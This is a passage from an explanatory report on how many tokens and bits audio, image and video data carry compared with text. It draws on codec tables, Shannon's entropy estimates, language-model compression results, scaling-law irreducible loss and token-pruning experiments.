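The second formula gives the bit rate at full token capacity, but the tokens' entropy can be lower. *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (Défossez, Copet and colleagues, 2022) describes a small language model trained on the tokens of the EnCodec codec, whose predictions were used to shrink the data by up to another 40%.

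| Codec and setting | Frames per second | Codebooks | Entries per codebook | Tokens per second | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, lowest setting | 75 | 2 | 1,024 | 150 | 1,500 |
| EnCodec, middle setting | 75 | 8 | 1,024 | 600 | 6,000 |
| EnCodec, highest setting | 75 | 32 | 1,024 | 2,400 | 24,000 |
| Mimi, Moshi's codec | 12.5 | 8 | 2,048 | 100 | 1,100 |
| WavTokenizer, high setting | 75 | 1 | 4,096 | 75 | 900 |
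| WavTokenizer, low setting | 40 | 1 | 4,096 | 40 | 480 |

The EnCodec figures are for recordings with 24,000 samples per second. Because later codebooks only correct the errors of earlier ones, a user can leave them out and still get recognisable sound. Meta trained a single EnCodec model to work at several settings, so it can turn one second of audio into 150 to 2,400 tokens, depending on the setting.

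Developers still use the method for new codecs. *HE-NAC* (2026) applies it separately to different frequency bands and reports "excellent" ratings from listeners at 23,000 bits per second, almost 50 times the bit rate of WavTokenizer's low setting. Codecs built for listening have different aims from codecs built for language models, so token counts for one kind are a poor guide to token counts for the other.

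### How few tokens are enough

Ji and colleagues wanted a codec with a single codebook so that a language model could process sound as one sequence, like text. Their main change was to enlarge the codebook. At 75 tokens per second, increasing it from 1,024 to 4,096 entries raised the score on UTMOS, a program that predicts how listeners would rate speech, from 3.50 to 4.05. A further increase to 16,384 entries brought no improvement, and the codec used only 27% of them, or about 4,400. Each token therefore had a real capacity of about 12 bits rather than the nominal 14.

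The original recordings scored 4.06, almost the same as WavTokenizer at 75 tokens per second. WavTokenizer scored 3.60 at 40 tokens per second, while DAC, a codec from the company Descript, scored 3.91 at 900. On PESQ, a measure that compares the restored speech with the original, DAC scored 3.91 and WavTokenizer only 2.37 at 75 tokens per second and 1.70 at 40. WavTokenizer's output sounds natural, but it differs more from the original recording than DAC's does. Its decoder probably fills in plausible detail that the tokens don't contain.

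Ji and colleagues also asked people to rate restored recordings on a scale of 0 to 100. For speech, WavTokenizer scored 96.1 at 75 tokens per second, and EnCodec scored 78.6 at 600. The results were similar for music (92.9 and 76.9) and for general sound (94.4 and 81.2). Ji and colleagues developed WavTokenizer themselves, and their comparison doesn't include its 40-token setting. Still, the differences are large enough to show that more tokens don't guarantee better sound, even for the same kind of recording.

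### Tokens and computation

Codecs with several codebooks complicate the rule that a token count measures computation. Mimi produces 100 tokens per second, so a model that processed them one after another would need 30,000 steps for five minutes of sound. Kyutai avoided this by dividing the work between two networks. The large network, with about 7 billion parameters, takes one step per frame and reads all the frame's tokens at once, summed into a single input. A much smaller network then predicts the next frame's tokens one by one.

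The large network therefore takes 12.5 steps per second. Applying the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D to it with 100 tokens per second would overestimate its computation by a factor of eight. The overestimate would be larger in conversation, because Moshi processes its own voice, the user's voice and a text version of its own words at the same time. Together these use 17 tokens per frame, or 212.5 per second, but the network still takes only 12.5 steps per second. In English conversation, about 65% of the tokens in the text stream are padding that keeps the words aligned with the sound, according to Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues.

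### Semantic and acoustic tokens

The codecs above are trained to reconstruct sound, so their tokens record the speaker's voice and the room's echo along with the words. Researchers call these acoustic tokens. Semantic tokens keep mainly what the speaker said. Borsos and colleagues made them from the output of w2v-BERT, a model trained to predict hidden segments of speech recordings. They sorted the lists of numbers it produced into 1,024 groups of similar lists and used each list's group number as its token. This gives 25 tokens, or 250 bits, per second. When a token repeated several times in a row, they kept only one copy, so the actual rate is lower and depends on the speech.

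Researchers tested how well each kind of token separates similar syllables, such as "bit" and "bet", spoken by the same person. The error rate was 6.7% for semantic tokens at 250 bits per second and 22.4% for SoundStream's acoustic tokens at 2,000 bits per second. Acoustic tokens were better for restoring speech, scoring 3.3 on an automatic scale of similarity to the original, compared with 1.1 for semantic tokens. The two kinds of token record different information, and a higher bit rate doesn't remove that difference. Even at 6,000 bits per second, semantic tokens scored only 1.4.

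In another experiment, Borsos and colleagues took the semantic tokens of real recordings and had their model, AudioLM, generate the missing acoustic tokens. The new recordings kept most of the words but rarely the original voice. A speech recognition program got 6.0% of the words wrong in them, compared with 2.5% in the originals. A network trained to recognise 291 speakers identified the original speaker in 3.2% of the new recordings, but in 100% of recordings restored from SoundStream's own tokens. Rhythm and intonation changed little. Borsos and colleagues conclude that semantic tokens fully capture the content. This is somewhat too strong, because most of the errors were in proper nouns, and a wrong name can change what a sentence means.

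Acoustic tokens alone are a poor basis for training a model to generate speech. When Borsos and colleagues trained a model on these tokens alone, it continued a recording with the right voice and background, but the speech was often close to babbling.

Mimi produces both semantic and acoustic tokens. Kyutai trained the first of its eight codebooks to match the output of WavLM, a speech model from Microsoft, so it records mainly the words, while the other seven record acoustic detail. At first, all eight formed a single chain, which reduced sound quality because the later codebooks had to correct whatever the first one left out. Kyutai therefore separated the semantic codebook from the chain and added its output to that of the other seven. Only 12.5 of Mimi's 100 tokens per second are semantic.

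### One hour of speech

The table below applies these rates to an hour of continuous English speech. The Gemini row uses 32 tokens per second, the rate in Google's 2025 developer documentation. Google has since changed its rates for video frames, so it may have changed this one too. The rate is consistent with the claim in *Gemini 2.5* that about three hours of video fit into a million tokens. At 66 tokens per second for the picture and 32 for the sound, a million tokens hold 2.8 hours of video.

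| Version | Tokens per second | Tokens per hour | Compared with the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 3 | 10,800 | 1 |
| Mimi, semantic codebook only | 12.5 | 45,000 | 4 times |
| Gemini, rate of 2025 | 32 | 115,200 | 11 times |
| WavTokenizer, low setting | 40 | 144,000 | 13 times |
| Mimi, all eight codebooks | 100 | 360,000 | 33 times |
| EnCodec, eight codebooks | 600 | 2,160,000 | 200 times |

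The transcript keeps only the words. Mimi's semantic codebook alone keeps the timing of the speech but loses most of the acoustic detail. WavTokenizer keeps the voice and sounds natural but differs from the original in detail. EnCodec stays closer to the original but uses 15 times as many tokens. Mimi with all eight codebooks also keeps the voice, with some loss of quality. All the codecs lose frequencies above 12,000 hertz, because 24,000 samples per second can't represent them. Gemini's losses are harder to judge because outsiders can't turn its input tokens back into sound. They can only test which questions about a recording the model answers correctly.

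The ratio of audio tokens to transcript tokens doesn't measure how much more a model could learn from the audio. A codec with a fixed frame rate uses the same number of tokens for a second of silence as for a second of speech. An hour of silence therefore takes 144,000 WavTokenizer tokens, the same as an hour of speech, even though its transcript would be empty.

For speech, the transcript provides a natural lower figure, because it captures a part of the recording that is clearly useful to a language model. Music and background sound have no equivalent. A transcript of a song preserves the lyrics but not the melody, and a transcript of a piano piece or a busy street is empty. Someone could write a description instead, but its length would depend on the writer rather than the sound. Sheet music records which notes to play but not how a particular pianist played them, and it doesn't exist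 for most sounds.

For music, semantic tokens are the closest equivalent to a transcript. Borsos and colleagues trained AudioLM on piano recordings without any written notes, and it continued short excerpts with fitting melody and rhythm. But developers choose the number of these tokens per second too. Anyone who converts the stock of audio into text-token equivalents, as Epoch AI does, can check the conversion factor for speech against transcripts but has no such check for other audio.

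### How developers report audio training data

Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues at Kyutai report Moshi's training data in hours. The main training used 7 million hours of audio, most of it containing English speech. Later training used 2,000 hours of telephone calls, 170 hours of other recorded conversations and over 20,000 hours of synthetic speech. The main training took a million steps, half of them on text. Each of the other steps used 16 hours of audio, for a total of about 8 million hours, or slightly more than one epoch.

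At Mimi's rate, 7 million hours amount to about 2.5 trillion tokens, more than the 2.1 trillion text tokens on which Kyutai trained Helium, the text model inside Moshi. Transcripts of the same hours, at 3 tokens per second, would contain only about 76 billion tokens, less than 4% of Helium's training data.

Hours of audio with the same token count can differ in how much of their content was recorded. The telephone calls had only 8,000 samples per second, and Kyutai used a program to add the missing high frequencies before encoding the calls with Mimi. An hour of these calls produces as many tokens per speaker as an hour of studio sound, but the tokens partly encode sound that the program added.

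In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used WavTokenizer to turn audio into tokens at 40 tokens per second. They trained their audio-only models on 5 to 25 billion audio tokens without repeats, which would correspond to 35,000 to 174,000 hours if every token represented sound. The true figures must be lower because some of the audio data alternates between sound and text, and the total includes the text tokens.

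Token counts from the two reports are comparable only if they use the same codec. Moshi's training audio comes to 2.5 trillion tokens with Mimi, which is 100 times the count for the largest audio-only dataset of Khandelwal and colleagues. With WavTokenizer, the same recordings would come to about 1 trillion tokens, or 40 times that count, and the difference between the two ratios is due entirely to the codecs.

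Comparing Moshi with Emu3.5 gives an even larger gap. BAAI's 790 years of video amount to about 6.9 million hours, almost the same as Moshi's main dataset, but BAAI kept only transcripts of the speech. Even if people had spoken English nonstop in these videos, the transcripts would have contributed at most about 100 billion tokens, compared with 2.5 trillion for a similar number of hours in Moshi's format.

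## Estimates from information theory and file compression

Counting bits avoids one weakness of counting tokens, which is that the count depends on the tokenizer. A second of speech can become 40 tokens or 2,400, but the smallest number of bits needed to restore the recording exactly is the same. Nobody can calculate this minimum for real data, but people's guesses, compression programs and trained models provide estimates. These agree fairly well for text, but for pictures and sound the answer depends heavily on how much detail has to be kept.

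### The entropy of English

Shannon, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), defined the entropy of a language as the average number of binary digits per letter after the most efficient possible translation into binary. Redundancy measures how far the structure of the language, such as the habit of U following Q, reduces this below the capacity:

redundancy = 1 − entropy / capacity

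An alphabet of 26 letters and a space has a capacity of log2 27, or 4.76 bits per character. Accounting for how often each letter occurs lowers the estimate to 4.03 bits. Statistics on pairs of letters lower it to 3.32 bits, and statistics on groups of three to about 3.1. Shannon had no tables for longer groups, so he relied on people's extensive knowledge of which letters are likely to come next.

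In Shannon's experiment, a person saw a text up to a certain point and guessed the next character until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the person needed one guess for 79 of them and two guesses for another 8. Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on) contains the same information as the passage. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could use the list to restore the text. Since most of the counts are 1, the list is much easier to compress than the original text.

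Shannon calculated upper and lower bounds for the entropy from how often each number of guesses occurred. When people could see the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right in 80 of 100 cases, and the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The redundancy of English is therefore between 73% and 87%. Shannon's rough estimate was 75%, and he thought that structure across paragraphs and chapters might raise it.

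The range is wide partly because a guess shows which letter a person considers most likely, but not how likely. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, point out that the bounds don't generally converge on the true entropy, however long the experiment lasts. They asked people to bet on the next character instead, and a winning bet returned 27 times the stake. The size of a bet shows how confident the person is, and the growth of their capital shows how predictable the text is.

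GPT-2's tokenizer averages 4.15 characters per token on books, so Shannon's range implies an entropy of about 2.5 to 5.4 bits per token. Token capacity is 15.6 bits, so even for text, capacity overstates the information by a factor of about three to six.

### Lossless compression and prediction

A lossless compressor shortens a file in such a way that a second program can restore every bit. Its output can't be shorter, on average, than the entropy of the data. How close it gets depends on how well it predicts, and a language model is a program for predicting the next symbol. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, explain how a method called arithmetic coding turns such a model into a compressor. Their example is the four-letter string AIXI:

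1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 0.45, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45.
2. After an A, the model gives 0.2 to another A and 0.6 to I. The encoder divides the interval in these proportions and keeps the part for I, from 0.09 to 0.36.
3. It does the same for X and the second I, which leaves the interval from 0.322 to 0.341.
4. It writes down a binary number that identifies a place inside this interval. The number is 0101010, or 7 bits instead of the 32 bits that four letters take up in an ordinary file.

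A decoder with the same model repeats the divisions to recover the text. The lower the probability the model gives a symbol, the more that symbol narrows the interval and lengthens the code. A sequence to which the model gives probability p takes about −log2 p bits, which is the training loss summed over its tokens. Training a language model to predict text is therefore the same as training it to compress text.

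In theory, the choice of tokenizer shouldn't change the total number of bits if the tokenizer is lossless, as text tokenizers are, because fewer tokens should contain more bits each. Delétang and colleagues tested this with small models trained on part of Wikipedia. Replacing single characters with a vocabulary of 20,000 entries reduced the compressed size from 22.9% of the original to 19.3% for a model with 200,000 parameters, but increased it from 6.4% to 9.0% for one with 38 million. The tokenizer affects how easily a particular model finds the regularities in a text.

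### Lossy compression

Image tokenizers and sound codecs usually don't keep everything. They are lossy, which means that they save bits by accepting some difference between the original and the restored version. Information theorists call the difference distortion and write R(D) for the smallest number of bits that keeps the average distortion at or below D. In the standard textbook example, the data are independent random values from a bell curve with variance σ² and the distortion is the squared error. The result is

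R(D) = ½ × log2(σ²/D) bits per value, for D up to σ²

A light level or a sound wave is a continuous quantity, so it has no definite number of bits until someone decides how much error to accept and which errors matter. Each additional bit per value reduces the squared error to a quarter, and an error of zero would take infinitely many bits.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of language in people and machines, cites an extreme example of compression. A program stores a picture as a caption with a little additional information, and an image generator redraws it from these. This takes as little as a few thousandths of a bit per pixel. At three thousandths, a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels would take about 3,100 bits, compared with 25 million uncompressed. The new picture shows the same kind of scene, so a viewer can tell that there is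 a car in the street but not what its number plate was.

Caltech Magazine's *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* gives about 8 million bits per second for a high-quality YouTube stream, and The New York Times (2024) gives about 5 million for high-definition video. Both are round figures from journalism, not measurements of entropy. Uncompressed video of 1,280 by 720 pixels at 24 frames per second takes 531 million bits per second. Streaming therefore removes about 99% of the bits, and most viewers are satisfied with the result. Some of this reduction comes from predicting each frame from its neighbours, and the rest comes from discarding detail.

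The range for speech is even larger. Xie and Alanwar report that CD-quality audio uses 705,600 bits per second per channel, and that telephone systems compress speech to between 4,750 and 23,850 bits per second while keeping it intelligible. The neural codecs described earlier go below 1,000. All these figures still include some information about the speaker's voice. For language alone, *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) reports an average rate of about 39 bits per second across 17 languages.

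Researchers calculated the information rate of speech by multiplying the information per syllable by the number of syllables per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by the French research organisation CNRS, gives 5 to 8 bits per syllable, depending on the language. At 39 bits per second, that is 7.8 to 4.9 syllables per second. Speakers of languages with less information per syllable talk faster, which nearly cancels out the difference.

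Even this figure depends on what the listener already knows. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate only 13 bits per second for an English presentation at 160 words per minute, using Shannon's estimate of about 1 bit per character. The difference probably comes from context, since someone who has followed the last few sentences can predict the next word far better than someone who knows only which syllables are common. Both estimates ignore tone of voice, so neither measures the full value of a recording for a model being trained to speak.

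### A language model that compresses pictures and speech

Delétang and colleagues tested how well models trained mainly on text compress other kinds of data. They used one gigabyte each of English Wikipedia, photographs and recordings of people reading audiobooks. They cut the photographs into patches of 32 by 64 pixels and converted them to greyscale, so that each pixel was one byte. They also reduced each sound sample to one byte. The models processed 2,048 bytes at a time and their parameters stayed fixed, so they could adapt to photographs only by using the preceding bytes of the same patch.

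The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. PNG is a lossless image format, FLAC is a lossless audio format, and gzip is a general-purpose compression program. These three could use longer stretches of data than the models could.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
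| Small model (3.2 million parameters, trained only on Wikipedia) | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla, the text model behind the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures than its detailed results, 43.4% of the original size for photographs and 16.4% for speech.) The small text model more than doubled the size of both. Large text models have evidently learned something general about finding patterns in a sequence that small ones haven't.

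This doesn't mean that Chinchilla can recognise what photographs show. When Delétang and colleagues gave it the left half of each row of pixels in a picture and had it generate the rest, its output was incoherent, though less noisy than gzip's. Much of the saving probably comes from simple regularities, such as neighbouring pixels having similar brightness. Chinchilla is also impractical as a compressor because the decoder needs its parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes. If they count as part of the compressed file, one gigabyte of photographs grows to more than 140 gigabytes.

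The results are more useful as upper limits on entropy. The limit is about 3.8 bits per pixel for images (48.0% of 8 bits) and about 27,000 bits per second for speech. Better models could lower both figures. The text figure of about 0.7 bits per character is less trustworthy because Chinchilla's training data included Wikipedia, so the model may have memorised some passages.

Part of the photograph figure also comes from a technical compromise. Chinchilla reliably accepts only 128 characters, but a byte has 256 possible values, so Delétang and colleagues removed the last bit of every byte and added it to the compressed file unchanged. If the published percentages include these bits, as the description of the method indicates, they account for 12.5 of the 48.0 percentage points for photographs and 12.5 of the 21.0 for speech. The last bit changes a pixel's brightness by one step in 256, which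 hardly anyone would notice.

The next table puts the estimates side by side. The streaming and language figures leave out information that the lossless ones include.

| Material | Estimate from | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| English text | Human guesses, Shannon | 0.6 to 1.3 per character |
| English text | Chinchilla, Delétang and colleagues | 0.7 per character |
| Grey photographs | PNG | 4.7 per pixel |
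| Grey photographs | Chinchilla | 3.8 per pixel |
| High-definition video | Streaming services (lossy) | 5 to 8 million per second |
| Read speech, 16,000 samples per second | FLAC | 40,000 per second |
| Read speech, 16,000 samples per second | Chinchilla | 27,000 per second |
| Speech, language content only | Syllables, Coupé and colleagues | 39 per second |

A second of speech takes up about 1,000 times as many bits when compressed with FLAC as its language content is estimated to contain. Data take many bits after compression when the compressor can't predict them, either because they are random or because the compressor isn't good enough. Random data take the most bits of all, at 100.8% of their original size when compressed with Chinchilla, so the FLAC figure doesn't mean that a model can learn 1,000 times as much from the recording.

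### Irreducible loss

A scaling law offers a way to tell these two cases apart. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers of many sizes at OpenAI to predict images one colour value at a time. They used about 100 million photographs from the web, reduced to between 8 by 8 and 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel became three tokens, one each for red, green and blue, with 256 possible values. The loss followed the same kind of curve as for text:

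L(x) = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

Here x is model size, compute or the amount of data, x₀ and α are constants, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which Henighan and colleagues interpret as the entropy of the data. The second term is the reducible loss, the extra loss from the model's imperfect predictions, and is an estimate of how much the model could still learn.

This interpretation assumes that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data would predict the images as well as anything could, which nobody can check. A different design might find regularities that transformers miss. The evidence is good at least for the smallest images, where models with about a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the irreducible loss (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, equal to 1.44 bits).

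An uncompressed image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. The irreducible loss is 6,806 nats, which is about 9,800 bits or 40% of the total. The other 60% is redundancy that a perfect model would predict. According to the fitted curve, a model trained with one petaflop/s-day of compute (a million billion operations per second for a day) would predict nearly all of this redundancy. Its reducible loss would be about 440 nats, or 630 bits, so about 94% of its total loss would be entropy that no amount of training could remove. Ten times the compute would reduce the 630 bits by only about a fifth.

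Henighan and colleagues also trained models on 64-by-64-pixel images encoded with discrete tokenizers, and on short videos. The table gives their results in bits, converted from nats.

| Data | Tokens | Token capacity | Irreducible loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 8 × 8 pixels | 192 | 8 bits | 4.5 bits |
| Image, 16 × 16 pixels | 768 | 8 bits | 3.8 bits |
| Image, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | 8 bits | 3.2 bits |
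| Image, 64 × 64 pixels, coarse tokenizer | 256 | 12 bits | 5.9 bits |
| Image, 64 × 64 pixels, fine tokenizer | 1,024 | 10 bits | 4.6 bits |
| Video, 16 frames of 64 × 64 pixels, coarse tokenizer | 4,096 | 12 bits | about 1.4 bits |

The coarse tokenizer turns an image of 64 by 64 pixels into tokens with a total entropy of about 1,500 bits, less than a sixth of the entropy of the 32 by 32 image in raw pixels. The larger image has less entropy because the tokenizer discards most of its detail before the model processes it. The same tokenizer's tokens have about a quarter as much entropy in videos as in still photographs, most likely because each frame resembles the one before. Some of this difference could also be because the photographs and videos came from different collections.

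Codebook tokens for still images contain more bits than text tokens. In the same paper, the best models that predicted captions from images had a loss of 2.6 nats, or 3.8 bits, per text token, compared with 4.6 and 5.9 bits for the image tokens. If bits determined a token's value in training, an image token would be worth more than a text token.

An object recognition experiment by Henighan and colleagues suggests the opposite. They took models trained to predict images of 32 by 32 pixels and trained them further to name the object in a picture. Larger models kept getting better at naming objects at a steady rate, even when their loss on predicting pixels had almost stopped falling. They conclude that much of the meaning of an image may lie in the last few bits before the irreducible loss. A label that picks one of 1,000 kinds of object contains at most 10 bits, about a thousandth of the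 entropy of an image this small.

Most of the other bits record fine detail, such as the exact shade of each patch of grass, that no model can predict and few tasks need. A count of image tokens includes all of this detail. Some unpredictable information is useful, though, such as the digits on a number plate or the names in a news report. The digits are as hard to predict as the noise from a camera sensor, so entropy alone can't separate useful information from noise. A better estimate has to specify what the information is about.

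### How many words a picture is worth

Henighan and colleagues did this by measuring how much an image and its caption reveal about each other, a quantity called mutual information. It equals the loss on one of them alone minus the loss when the model can also see the other:

I(image, caption) = L(caption) − L(caption, given the image)

In theory, exchanging the image and the caption gives the same result. Real models are imperfect, so the two directions can differ.

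Henighan and colleagues trained separate models for each direction, using image-caption pairs from the web. The text-to-image models predicted an image from its caption, and the image-to-text models did the reverse. Each image had 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 colour values, and they cut or padded each caption to 128 text tokens. They trained ten text-to-image models, with about 98,000 to 679 million parameters. They trained only eight image-to-text models, leaving out the two largest sizes, so the largest had 157 million parameters.

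The study measured how much a caption helped by comparing a text-to-image model's loss on the image with the real caption and with a blank one. For the image-to-text models, it compared the loss on the caption with and without the image. A model that has never seen a blank caption might do badly just because the input is unfamiliar, so every model was trained for another 10,000 steps on an even mixture of complete pairs and pairs with either the image or the caption blank. Without this extra training, the estimated mutual information was about twice as large.

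The result was about 8 nats, or 11.5 bits. Dividing 8 nats by the best image-to-text models' loss of 3.4 nats per word of caption gives 2.4 words. Henighan and colleagues conclude that an image of 32 by 32 pixels is worth only about 2 to 3 words for their best models.

The paper is inconsistent about which models produced the 8-nat figure. It first describes the figure as what "billion-parameter" models learn about the image from the caption, which is the text-to-image direction, but later in the same section calls it the image-to-text mutual information. Both descriptions can hardly be right, because the paper also reports much larger mutual information for the text-to-image models. The first is more likely to be correct, since only the text-to-image models had close to a billion parameters. In that case, the calculation divides a text-to-image result by an image-to-text result, and using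 image-to-text models alone would give fewer than 2 to 3 words.

In either case, the figure measures the overlap between a tiny image and its caption, expressed in words of caption. It doesn't measure the information in the image, whose irreducible loss in these experiments was about 6,000 nats, or 750 times the overlap. It also doesn't measure the amount of text that would improve a model as much as training on the image would. Villalobos and colleagues nevertheless draw on it when they convert images into text tokens.

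The result is a poor guide to an ordinary photograph. At 32 by 32 pixels, faces are hard to recognise and print is illegible. A photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 1,024 times as many pixels, but the 2 to 3 words can't simply be multiplied by 1,024, because neighbouring pixels mostly repeat each other. The models were also weak. Mutual information kept rising with the logarithm of model size, and Henighan and colleagues estimated that it would take about 3 trillion parameters to double the share of the caption that a text-to-image model uses.

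The captions also limit the estimate, because an image can't share more information with a caption than the caption contains. Better models or sharper photographs can't remove this limit. The largest text-to-image models used about 10% of the information in the captions, so if the 8-nat figure comes from those models, an average caption contained about 80 nats, or roughly 24 words at 3.4 nats per word. The method could not have valued a picture at more than that. Many captions also had little to do with their pictures. With careful descriptions of several hundred words each, the same method might well give a much higher value.

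### The bytes that reach a child's eyes

Some researchers argue from human perception that visual data are worth far more than text. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, argues that a small child takes in more data through the eyes than the largest language models receive as text. The child learns from this data how objects move and fall, which text describes only in part. He concludes that training on text alone can't produce human-level intelligence and that models should learn from video and similar data.

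The size of the visual stream depends on where one measures it. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, while the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain, can carry at most about 100 million. The optic nerve figure assumes a million nerve fibres, each carrying 50 electrical pulses per second at 2 bits per pulse. Xie and Alanwar cite a lower estimate of roughly 10 million bits per second, based on recordings from guinea pig retinas and scaled up to the human eye.

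A child who is awake for 11 hours a day spends about 58 million seconds awake in the first four years. At 10 to 100 million bits per second, one eye would send the brain between 72 and 720 terabytes in that time. The 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's training set, at 4.57 bytes each, come to about 69 terabytes, so the child's total is about 1 to 10 times as large. Counting both eyes would double the child's total, but the two eyes see nearly the same scene.

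So LeCun's comparison is plausible for raw data, though the margin is not wide at the lower rate. Both streams still contain redundancy. English text shrinks to about an eighth of its size at 1 bit per character. The visual stream would probably shrink much more, because a child often looks at the same room for hours and neighbouring nerve fibres carry signals from overlapping parts of the scene.

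Zheng and Meister measure what people do and estimate a very different rate, about 10 bits per second. An expert typist, for example, types 2 words, or 10 characters, per second, and each character has about 1 bit of entropy. The record holder in a memory contest studied a shuffled deck of 52 cards for 12.74 seconds. The order of the cards contains 226 bits, so the rate was about 18 bits per second. Other activities in their survey range from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to 30–50 for recognising objects.

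This rate counts only differences that affect the result of a task. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, while pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. At 10 bits per second, a child's first four years of waking life amount to about 72 megabytes. The child could have received a million to ten million times as much through one eye. Even at 1 bit per character, Llama 3's training text would contain about 120,000 times as much information as those 72 megabytes.

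The two figures are less contradictory than they look because they correspond to different choices about what to preserve in lossy compression. The first includes every difference in the signal from the eye, and the second includes only those that change what a person does. Neither measures learning, and a person may learn a good deal from things that affect no action at the time. Zheng and Meister discuss this objection using an experiment in which growing up surrounded by vertical stripes altered the wiring of kittens' visual cortex. The kittens saw lines across a range of only about 40 degrees instead of the normal 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that learning this restriction completely takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits.

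That calculation shows how compact a learned rule can be, but it is weak evidence that a child learns little by looking. It covers only one property of the scene, and the total for everything a child learns this way is unknown. A short rule can also be very useful. In the four-letter sequence example, the table of partners takes at most 8 bits to write down, yet it saves a model 1,000 bits on a sequence of 1,000 tokens. The number of bits in a rule is a poor guide to how much data a learner needs to discover it or how often it will be useful.

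Evidence from language learning gives LeCun's argument some support. According to Xie and Alanwar, a person has heard and read between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, 1,000 to 100,000 times fewer than a large language model is trained on. The visual stream could make up the difference, but so could the other senses, innate abilities or a more efficient way of learning.

People born blind provide a partial test. They have never received data through the optic nerve, yet what they learn from language about how animals look mostly agrees with what sighted people know. Xie and Alanwar report that colour is the main exception. For this kind of knowledge, a modest amount of language can therefore replace most of what the eyes would have provided, even though the visual stream is many orders of magnitude larger.

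## Experiments that remove image, video and audio tokens

If most of the bits in a picture record detail that few tasks need, a model should work without many of its image tokens. Researchers test this by removing tokens and measuring how far the model's score falls on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The score often falls only slightly on general questions about a scene, even with three quarters of the tokens removed, but it falls much more when the model has to read small print or point to an object.

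### An image in 32 tokens

The discrete tokenizers described earlier tie each token to a fixed square of the picture, so a patch of empty sky takes as many tokens as a face of the same size. Yu, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 32 Tokens for Reconstruction and Generation*, presented a tokenizer called TiTok that drops this rule. It works as follows:

1. TiTok cuts an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patches and adds 32 extra tokens that don't belong to any place in the picture.
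2. A Vision Transformer processes the patches and extra tokens together, so each extra token can collect information from the whole image.
3. TiTok discards the output for the patches and replaces each of the 32 extra tokens with the closest entry in a codebook.
4. A second Vision Transformer receives the 32 entries and 256 identical placeholders, from which it rebuilds the picture.

The codebook of the final version has 4,096 entries, so each token can carry 12 bits and the whole image 384 bits. The paper also reports a codebook of 1,024 entries, but only for preliminary tests. Villalobos and colleagues derive 22 text tokens per image from TiTok, so the codebook size affects their projection.

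Yu and colleagues measured quality with FID, a score that compares two collections of images by the features that a recognition network finds in them, where lower is better. TiTok scored 2.21 with 32 tokens, and an older tokenizer scored 2.28 with 256 tokens from a codebook of 1,024 entries, or 2,560 bits per image. FID doesn't check whether each rebuilt picture matches its own original.

Much of TiTok's quality comes from its decoder. Yu and colleagues froze the encoder and codebook and trained only the decoder further, which improved the score from 5.48 to 2.21 (lower is better). The tokens contained the same information as before, but the decoder had become better at turning them into convincing pictures of the kinds found in ImageNet.

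Henighan and colleagues' irreducible loss implies roughly 9,800 bits for a far smaller image of 32 by 32 pixels. TiTok's 384 bits are less than 4% of that, so it can't be keeping most of the detail. It seems to keep mainly the content of the scene. When Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output, the classifier's accuracy at identifying objects rose as the number of tokens fell. Larger networks also needed fewer tokens for the same quality. A version with an 86-million-parameter encoder scored 1.70 with 64 tokens, and one with a 22-million-parameter encoder scored 1.71 with 128.

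### A larger model or more image tokens

A model that only answers questions about an image doesn't have to reconstruct the image, so developers can shorten its input by merging tokens or discarding some of them (pruning). Li, Goyal and colleagues (2024) asked in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* whether it is better to save computation this way or by using a smaller language model.

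They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. An image encoder produced 576 tokens per picture, and a small network merged these into 144, 64, 36, 16, 4 or 1. Li and colleagues averaged the error over nine benchmarks of visual reasoning and fitted the results for all but the largest model with

error = (A/N^α) × (B/T^β) + D

where N is the number of parameters in the language model, T is the number of tokens it processes, and the other letters are constants. They estimated α at 0.077 and β at 0.015. Halving the number of tokens therefore raises the part of the error above D by about 1%, while halving the number of parameters raises it by about 5%. Either change halves the cost of an answer. The formula predicted the errors of the 14-billion-parameter model to within 2%.

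For a fixed budget, the best choice was thus the largest model that fit the budget, with very few image tokens. A single image token was best when the text of the question stayed the same and could be processed in advance. When the model had to process 50 new text tokens for each question, the best number was about 16, because removing a few more image tokens would hardly have reduced the total number of tokens. The result reversed on two benchmarks that require reading text in images, where halving the image tokens raised the error by about 3.4% and halving the parameters raised it by 2%.

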